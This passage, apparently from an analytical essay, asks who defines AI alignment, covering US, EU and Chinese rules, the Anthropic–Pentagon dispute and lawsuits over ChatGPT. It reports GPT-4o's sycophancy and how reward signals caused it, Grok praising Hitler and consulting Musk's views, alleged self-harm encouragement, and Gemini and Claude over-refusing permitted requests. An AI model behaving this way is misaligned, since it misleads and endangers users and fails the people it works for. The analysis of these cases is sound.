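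Officials did press OpenAI for information. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in August to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the company published its report. But nothing in CyberScoop's account suggests that they asked OpenAI to train its agents differently. They may have affected how much the company disclosed, although OpenAI had promised a technical report before they wrote.

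The written rules changed more slowly. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August, but the additions listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concern teenagers and the model's capabilities and limits. OpenAI issued clearer guidance on authorisation and human oversight on 29 October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this followed growing scrutiny after the attack, but the timing doesn't establish that the scrutiny caused the change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the update to the company's models taking more consequential actions, and says the underlying values were already in the document. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

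Most likely, OpenAI was already moving in this direction and the attack made the work urgent and more specific. OpenAI reported that the response caused significant costs and delays, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. But the company wrote the new wording, and a few months is too short a time to judge whether the change will last. The incident is therefore weak evidence that critics can force a shift. It is also weak evidence of developer control, because OpenAI neither planned nor wanted the event that changed its priorities.

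### Two hard cases

Suppose a court is about to order a company to stop its chatbot from endorsing sudden changes to medication. The company expects this and writes such a rule itself the day before the ruling. The plaintiffs then drop the case, so the court never issues the order, and the company can call the change voluntary.

The company's new rule is still a forced shift, because without the court the company would have left its rules alone. Brey discusses a servant who cooks his landlord a good dinner to win favour, although the landlord never asked for it. Brey defines the exercise of power as intentional, so he denies that the landlord has exercised it, but he accepts that the dinner results from the power relation between them. A forced shift requires only that the change result from such a relation. The rule would be a forced shift even if the judge had privately decided in the company's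 favour, because fear of the court would still have produced it.

By acting a day early, the company can write a narrower rule than the judge would have and avoid a ruling that the next plaintiff could cite. Outsiders have forced a change in the written rules, but who is entitled to decide them is still unsettled. The change may also last only as long as the legal threat, since the company could quietly delete the new rule a year later.

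Suppose a company keeps its models and rules the same, but everyone else stops using its definition of alignment. Researchers judge chatbots by their effects on users' health, journalists call a chatbot misaligned when it flatters people, and officials draw up their own list of failures. Nobody has forced the company to change anything, but it has lost control of the meaning because other people have established a new one against its wishes.

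Forced shifts can therefore show that developers lack control of the word's meaning. Because the absence of such shifts can't show that developers have control, an observer also has to look at how people outside the companies use the word. Losing control of the word's meaning would not by itself make a company lose control of its product.

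## Who writes the rules models must follow

The critics' first premise is that developers write the rules their models follow. Governments are the outsiders best placed to disprove it, because they can pass laws, withhold contracts and keep products off the market. The United States, the European Union and China have all given developers some rules for how models should behave, but they differ widely in how much they left for the companies to write.

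### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means its developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

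The order also adds to the list of failures by treating "diversity, equity, and inclusion", in which it includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, as the main dogma to keep out. But it applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market.

A developer can demonstrate neutrality mostly with its own documents. Under the order, it may disclose its specification, its test results or its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model). In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to request, at minimum, the company's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides, and a channel for reporting biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own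 bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases in May.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in the autumn after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics to look for five kinds of bias, such as voicing a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November, used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two answers were equally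 good. Under this grading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself was even-handed on 94% of the pairs and GPT-5 on 89%.

The two figures for OpenAI's models are compatible. OpenAI was estimating how often bias appears in ordinary use, when most people aren't asking about politics, while Anthropic tested only political questions. But an official choosing a chatbot could form opposite impressions of GPT-5, depending on which test she read.

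The order probably didn't change either company's rules much. In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI already told its models to assume an objective point of view. The February 2025 revision, which emphasized intellectual freedom, also came before the order. OpenAI may have been anticipating what Trump would want, since he had taken office a month earlier, but that can't explain the 2024 text. The order may have led the companies to publish their bias tests sooner. Publishing them placed little burden on the companies, each company chose its own definition of bias, and Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office renews it. By the four tests, this is weak evidence that the government forced a shift.

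Anthropic may even have influenced Vought's guidance. The guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as its example of a bias test, and Vought issued it four weeks after Anthropic published a test of that kind. Researchers were using paired prompts before Anthropic did, so this could be a coincidence.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups.

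The code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the tendencies that can make a model risky, the code separately lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. This official document therefore includes three of the five meanings of alignment, and it doesn't rank them.

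OpenAI provides the best evidence that the code changed something. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its own safety framework. Three months later the code made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must address, and OpenAI signed. The two categories aren't identical, but OpenAI had just shortened its own list of risks when it agreed to a list that other people had written. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

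Companies have a lot of discretion within that list. Each writes its own safety framework and decides how much of each risk to accept, if it can justify that choice to the European Commission. Nobody knows yet how strong the justification must be, because the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

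The companies also took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that large developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters while other participants had much less access. Unequal access is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't alone show which sentences the companies changed.

American lawmakers have let developers write even more of the rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but they write the framework themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A law like SB 53 does constrain a company, which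 can no longer quietly ignore its own framework. But it also gives official standing to rules that the company wrote, roughly as the critics' first premise would predict.

Most of what a chatbot says falls outside these texts. If a federal health agency offered a chatbot to the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, Trump's order would require the chatbot to tell her the truth about withdrawal. The developer would still write the rule on whether it should then support her decision, because neither the order nor the European code settles that.

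### Socialist values by examination

China gives its developers much less freedom. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of those values, and sets a test for models. The developer assembles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. Here the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China.

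This is a forced shift at all four levels. Officials wrote the requirement, listed what counts as a failure and set the pass mark, and developers must pass before offering a chatbot to the public. The requirement has been in place since 2023. Meeting it takes developers time and means withholding answers that users might want. American developers face no such rule, and their models don't refuse the same political questions, so Chinese companies probably wouldn't have arrived at these refusals by themselves.

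Chalkidis finds that Alibaba's models follow Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" principles, but inside China the state has a large say in what "harmless" covers. The same three words can describe both a chatbot that will discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and one that won't.

Beijing's authority has limits too. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, and people elsewhere can retrain them. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek so that it would answer questions it had previously avoided.

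### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A lawsuit provided evidence, unavailable from developers' own documents, that a large customer pressed a developer to change its rules. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a more permissive usage policy than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the military used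 Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include a similar clause in every AI contract it signed.

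Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats conflict, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

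Anthropic refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

Anthropic's agreement to drop some of its restrictions is the clearest sign of a forced shift in the American cases. The department demanded the change and supplied the central phrase, and Lin's account doesn't suggest that the company had planned it. But the talks collapsed over the other two restrictions, so the concessions had little chance to take effect.

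Anthropic kept its rule on those two. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller developer might not have survived that loss. Anthropic's resources helped it hold out, which gives some support to the structural-power reading. The loss is also evidence that keeping control over its own rules can be very expensive for a developer.

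Holding out also didn't give Anthropic control over the military's other AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's protections were "safety theater". By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Each developer may write the rules for its own model, but a customer with several suppliers can choose among their rules.

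### Alignment or manipulation

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the constitutional protection of speech. She also struck down the designation made under one of the statutes, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The department could still choose another supplier, and it had a second designation to rely on. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael soon announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

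A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that "manipulate" must mean something malicious in this list. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which he considered manipulating how it functions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the statute did require malice.

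The two courts thus used different names for much the same training. Lin, relying on Anthropic's evidence, wrote that the company uses "alignment" techniques to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Katsas described training Claude to refuse as manipulation.

Lin and the appeals court also seem to have read one episode differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic promptly fixed the problem. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court counted Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency as evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting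 down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and Steptoe says it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour. Neither judge was deciding what "alignment" means, but the appeals court's ruling affects who can safely write a model's rules. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the way a developer trains a model can now be a supply-chain risk even if the developer can't access the model after delivery. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the reasoning could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

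A model that carries out every lawful order has also been deliberately trained to do so, but no defence department would call that training a risk. So in practice, the buyer's wishes would determine which kinds of training get a supplier excluded.

### The export-control order

The government stopped Anthropic's models by another route in June 2026. *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. An outside company had claimed that it could get around their safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim, but it could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone three days after their release.

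Anthropic is unlikely to have withdrawn its newest products by choice, and the government imposed the terms. By the tests of cause, wording and cost, this was a stronger intervention than the "woke AI" order. But an export control restricts who may have a model, and a developer can comply without changing its behaviour specification. Anthropic still decided how Fable 5 should answer people, even though the government decided whether they could use it. The threat of another shutdown might make a company build stronger safeguards, but the company would still choose what they protect against.

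### When a government overrides a developer

A developer that loses to a government evidently lacks control, but the loss does not necessarily count against the critics. Many of them object that a few powerful people decide for everyone else, and that may still be true when a ministry decides instead of a company.

If every supplier accepted the Pentagon's clause, a military model would be aligned if it did what its user intended, within the law. The contract would no longer address Anthropic's concerns about reliability and the rights of people under surveillance. The Americans the military might watch took no part in the negotiations, much like the residents in LaCroix's example of crime-prediction software. The party arguing for a limit on their behalf was Anthropic, a company with its own interests.

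Other developers might also stop proposing limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the appeals court in October, writing that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the next company will drop its objection before it meets with the government, and outsiders will see no dispute, which would give the government the agenda-setting power that Lukes describes.

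The opposing case is serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the military depends on reserving control over lawful uses. Hegseth made a democratic version of the argument when he complained about "unelected tech executives". That argument should carry weight with anyone who worries about corporate power, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A clause permitting any lawful use also leaves the limits to Congress and the courts, where many people would say they belong. But if the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, as Amodei says of surveillance, "lawful" includes uses that no legislature considered.

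The European code leaves several meanings of alignment available, so developers get to choose among them. China's standard shifts much of that choice from developers to officials, who allow fewer answers. Chinese citizens who understand alignment differently have gained nothing from their companies' loss of control. The "woke AI" order does the same thing more mildly. It weakens the companies' claim to decide what bias is, but it also decides in advance that systemic racism is a dogma, when plenty of researchers consider it a finding.

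A government can avoid that trade only by giving other people a way to object. Vought's guidance does this in a very small way. It requires agencies to let their staff report answers that violate the two principles, but the staff can't report that the principles themselves are wrong.

In the United States, the attempt to end the argument has so far drawn more people into it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups and 149 former judges. Probably few of them had any say before in what Claude should refuse. They still have no vote, but they are arguing in open court about terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been working out by email.

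On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

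## Who decides what counts as a failure

Governments can name a failure in a law or a code, as the European Union did with harmful manipulation. Most people who object to a chatbot can't do that, but they can post screenshots, cancel their subscriptions or, if they think it injured someone, sue. The critics' second premise, that developers decide which behaviours count as failures of alignment, holds only if companies can disregard such objections.

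### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days users noticed that it praised nearly everything. One posted a reply in which the chatbot said it was proud of them for stopping their medication. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this habit of telling people what they want to hear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on 27 April that the model had become too "sycophant-y", and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

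OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains a model on several reward signals at once, and for this update it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

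An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen gradually. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the engineers take a weighted average, with weight w on the thumbs ratings, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.4 + 0.5w. The candid answer stays ahead until w passes about 0.57, and then training starts to favour flattery. Several increases in w could each look harmless before one pushed it past that point.

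OpenAI's checks missed the model's flattery because none of them measured it. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not mention flattery. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

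The company then changed how it approves releases. It said problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try models early. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI published its sycophancy score, which was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better).

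When users complained about sycophancy, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had been publishing on it since 2022, and OpenAI had already instructed its models to avoid it in the February 2025 Model Spec. But a company can prohibit a behavior in its specification and still release a model that shows it, if it doesn't test for that behavior before launch. The complaints made sycophancy one of the problems that could stop a release.

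That is a forced shift, at least in its timing. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk for a while, so it might have added the tests eventually, but probably not that spring. The change also lasted at least until the next major model. But OpenAI kept control of the details, because it wrote the tests and decides how much flattery is acceptable in its next model.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

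GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and many users were furious. Some said they had lost a friend, others a collaborator whose habits they knew. Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers could keep the old model. A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

The protesters wanted the milder warmth that GPT-4o had before the April update and again after OpenAI removed it. Three days before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some people considered the model's warmth a danger to users, but the protesters paid for the product because of it and saw the colder replacement as the failure.

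The users who protested had a reasonable case. Adults usually know better than a software company what is good for them, and losing a familiar companion can hurt whether or not anyone approves of the attachment. But wanting to keep talking to a chatbot is poor evidence that the conversations help, since a person who has become dependent on one would protest at least as loudly as a person who has benefited.

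The protest changed which models people could use and how GPT-5 came across, but OpenAI continued to treat flattery and emotional dependency as failures. It still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users chose it each day, though that is a large number of people for a product of ChatGPT's size.

The two GPT-4o episodes also suggest that public pressure takes less power away from developers when the public is divided. In April most people who complained wanted the same thing, and OpenAI gave in. By August one group wanted less warmth and another wanted more, so the company had to choose between them.

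### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

Google had retreated under similar pressure in February 2024. People who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 or of America's founders received images of people of several races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

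Google kept the feature off for about six months, even though rivals offered theirs. Nobody at the company defended the pictures, so there was little dispute that something had failed. People disagreed about what had failed: Google described a tuning error, while many critics saw political ideology. Seventeen months after users shared screenshots of the pictures, Trump's order against "woke AI" cited the altered historical figures to help justify a federal purchasing rule.

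In a different scandal on 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on Musk's social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and targeted users with Jewish surnames. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, argues that Grok was working exactly as intended, because Musk owned the company and controlled the training.

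xAI's own account doesn't support quite so simple a reading. The company said that outdated code had made Grok echo users' posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the code contained instructions such as not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. The instructions were deliberate, then, but the praise of Hitler probably wasn't. xAI deleted posts, removed the code and apologised.

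Users soon found that the newest version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI acknowledged this, treated it as a fault, and instructed Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If a model's owner could simply decide what alignment means, xAI could have defined it as agreement with the owner and defended the searches.

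xAI kept its most important customer despite the outcry. Less than a week after the posts, the defence department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the company, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Public anger had got the posts taken down and led the same people who had written the instructions to rewrite them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A court, unlike a crowd of users, can order a company to act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They allege, but have not proved, that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and drew him away from his family.

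Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. If those counts are right, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines also allege that OpenAI could block such conversations and chose not to, although it uses the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. In effect, they accuse the company of preventing failures that exposed it to claims from copyright holders but not failures to stop conversations about self-harm.

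In October, the family's lawyers changed their accusation against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the result of "deliberate design choices". The lawyers' main new evidence was the Model Spec.

The lawyers describe two revisions to OpenAI's guidelines, which from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse when a user raised self-harm, for example with "I can't answer that." On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published new rules instructing the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its category of "disallowed content" and instructed the model to "take extra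 care in risky situations". The lawyers say OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged.

They connect the second revision to Adam's behaviour. In their summary of *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 200 in March and 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures are consistent with the new rules having made him worse, but also with a teenager becoming more ill that winter and turning to the chatbot more often, regardless of its rules.

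The lawyers' reading of the rules is also open to challenge. In the May 2024 passage, OpenAI told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and in the February text it kept a separate instruction not to encourage self-harm. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts and receives a flat refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else, so a rule against abandoning the conversation can be meant to protect the user. A company could also write the same rule to keep people talking. The text alone can't establish OpenAI's purpose, so the Raines would need testimony or internal documents to prove their reading.

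OpenAI could lose even if the rules were well meant. Under California law, a product's design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on whether the product followed its maker's specification, so a jury could find a chatbot defective even if it obeyed the Model Spec in every conversation. The second premise would then be false, at least for that product, because the jury rather than OpenAI would have decided what counted as a failure.

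In its answer to the suit, filed in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributed it in whole or part to his "misuse" of the product, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. It also said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

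### New rules on self-harm, reliance and minors

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised improvements. A week later it announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. Altman said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. In December OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, and in January 2026 it began using software to estimate which users were minors.

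The most important change for the second premise came on 27 October 2025. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered self-harm. On the same day, it revised the Model Spec to tell models to support users' relationships with other people and avoid reinforcing delusions. These changes extended the list of failures to cover part of the user's welfare that the developers' usual accounts of harmlessness had left out.

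OpenAI published figures with the announcement. More than 170 clinicians had helped it define good answers and judge the models. Each percentage below is the share of difficult test conversations in which a model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 after the October update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |
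| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The reported improvements are large, but OpenAI chose the conversations, recruited the clinicians and scored the answers with its own automated graders. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. A score of 97% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's definition of a good answer about reliance, and is weaker evidence that fewer people became dependent.

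The lawsuit may have prompted some of these changes, but OpenAI was probably working on reliance before the case. Thubron says that several changes resulted from the suit, and the dates fit. The lawyers complained in their summary that the guidelines in force when Adam died remained unchanged, and OpenAI revised them five days after the amended complaint. But OpenAI could not have recruited 170 clinicians and retrained a model in five days. Three weeks before the Raines sued, it had also admitted GPT-4o's trouble with emotional dependency and said that GPT-5 had already reduced the problem.

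The protections for minors are better evidence of pressure, although the Raines were not the only ones applying it. The day before they sued, 44 state attorneys general had warned AI companies about children and chatbots. In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable", as Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports. OpenAI needed both officials' approval to restructure as a more conventional business. They gave it in October, on terms that included a safety committee under the nonprofit parent that can halt a release. This changed who could decide, although OpenAI's own directors sit on the committee.

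The Raines wanted the court to order OpenAI to introduce mandatory age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also wanted an independent monitor to audit the company every quarter, as Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* notes. OpenAI provided the parental controls and chose to estimate users' ages instead of verifying everyone's. Its announcements that autumn didn't include the monitor, which was the demand that would have let somebody else judge whether its safeguards worked.

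The company also loosened some restrictions. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health and could now relax the rules for most adults. If the earlier caution was a response to bad publicity, the change may mean that the pressure had eased. The timing fits equally well with OpenAI's explanation that better safeguards had made the blunt restrictions unnecessary.

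### The states sue

By the end of 2025, officials were using the researchers' word "sycophantic." In December, 42 attorneys general told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to curb "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter cited at least six deaths in which chatbots were allegedly involved. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's launch tests had not included one for flattery.

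On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the opening paragraph of the complaint, the state Attorney General's office responds "Not so" to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans and one, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the complaints. Iowa calls ChatGPT "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect [minors'] data with no parental oversight". Idaho accuses OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT was "a safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first". West Virginia writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

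OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many competing products lack. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* that the company also says 90% of its teenage users turn to ChatGPT only for learning, skill-building or productivity. That figure may be accurate, but the lawsuits are mainly about what happens to the other tenth.

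The states' legal theory differs from the Raines'. The states accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, but they rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, which forbid a company to mislead its customers. Under these laws, the failure is the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it sold, so OpenAI's promises give it considerable say over what counts as a failure. A developer that promised less could be liable for less. Promising less would not reduce its liability under the Raines' claim of defective design.

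Some of the states' demands do go beyond the company's promises. They want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values", according to a Reuters summary in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). If a judge agreed, alignment would become a legal condition for developing such models, and the suits would extend beyond what ChatGPT says to children to cover OpenAI's research.

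Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach defended going to court rather than waiting for Congress. He said more than 150 AI bills had been introduced there and most had not even received a committee vote, so it would be "foolish" to wait (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). Texas filed its own suit on 23 October (Brewer, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026). A week earlier, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) had announced three more private cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

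The courts have decided very little so far. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the case duplicated another in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg let both continue because they raise different questions. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, a Florida judge declined at a preliminary stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

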